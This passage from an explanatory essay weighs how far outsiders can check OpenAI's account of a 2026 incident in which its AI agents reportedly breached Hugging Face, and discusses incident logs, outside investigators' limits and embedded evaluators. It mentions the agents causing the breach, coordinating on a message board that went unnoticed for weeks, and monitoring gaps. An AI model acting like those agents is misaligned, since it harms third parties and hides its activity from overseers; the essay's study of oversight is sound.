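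The account of the Hugging Face attack partly passes this test. Hugging Face had its own evidence, including more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Outside investigators had the agents' transcripts. If OpenAI had invented a milder version, somebody would probably have noticed. Outsiders have no similar way to check what OpenAI says about incidents that only it knows about, or about its reasons for continuing the tests.

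OpenAI published damaging facts, such as the advice of 27 June, although critics object that a firm that chooses what to reveal will pick what suits it. The lawsuit similarly accuses the company of ignoring or missing warning signs. Publishing those facts may have reduced trust in OpenAI. By Jacovi and Miller's standard, that would be a success if the distrust is deserved, but it gives the next company a reason to disclose less.

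Wijk and colleagues write that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. Still, investigators who rely on a company's goodwill for future access are less independent than those with a legal right to it.

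OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside reviewers' report. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so they paraphrased others. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important removals that they could not disclose, and they said it had not. This is a modest safeguard, because readers who can't see the missing material at least have an outsider's judgement of how much it matters.

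### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The usual reply to critics is that outsiders can check what a company chooses to reveal. The Decoder reports that METR has called for AI companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

A complete log would make selective disclosure much riskier for a company. Suppose it has logged 80 incidents and wants to hide ten serious ones. If the company chooses which 20 an auditor sees, she may see none of the ten. If she picks 20 at random, she has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the log contains only what somebody noticed and recorded. For example, OpenAI's incident leaders still did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board in early July, although the first known post dates from 12 May.

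Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company for weeks or months with access close to an employee's, could find such things earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is strong in this case because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where it runs. Incomplete monitoring was one of the things that went wrong in July.

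On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will study the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal computation during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is more an adviser than an auditor. Depending on the task, assessors may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

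Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI keeps too much control. In many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and can choose which of its staff they talk to. It may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these complaints concern published terms that anyone can read.

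*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is more favourable. Mowshowitz considers the four groups credible and is glad that OpenAI let them in without being forced to. He thinks the arrangement may well satisfy the White House accord but falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

The terms give readers some protection. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. If OpenAI refuses them a set of records, the team can presumably say so, and readers can trust the conclusions less, but the team cannot say what the records would have shown.

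The control that matters most is probably the choice of staff. Code and transcripts can show what the models did, but to find out why somebody let a test continue, an assessor has to ask that person. METR's work at least covers monitoring, which the August investigation left out. OpenAI says public reports will follow. A report that revealed a serious failure OpenAI had not disclosed would be good evidence that the assessors can check the company. A favourable report would be harder to interpret, because readers would need to know what the assessors had been free to look for.
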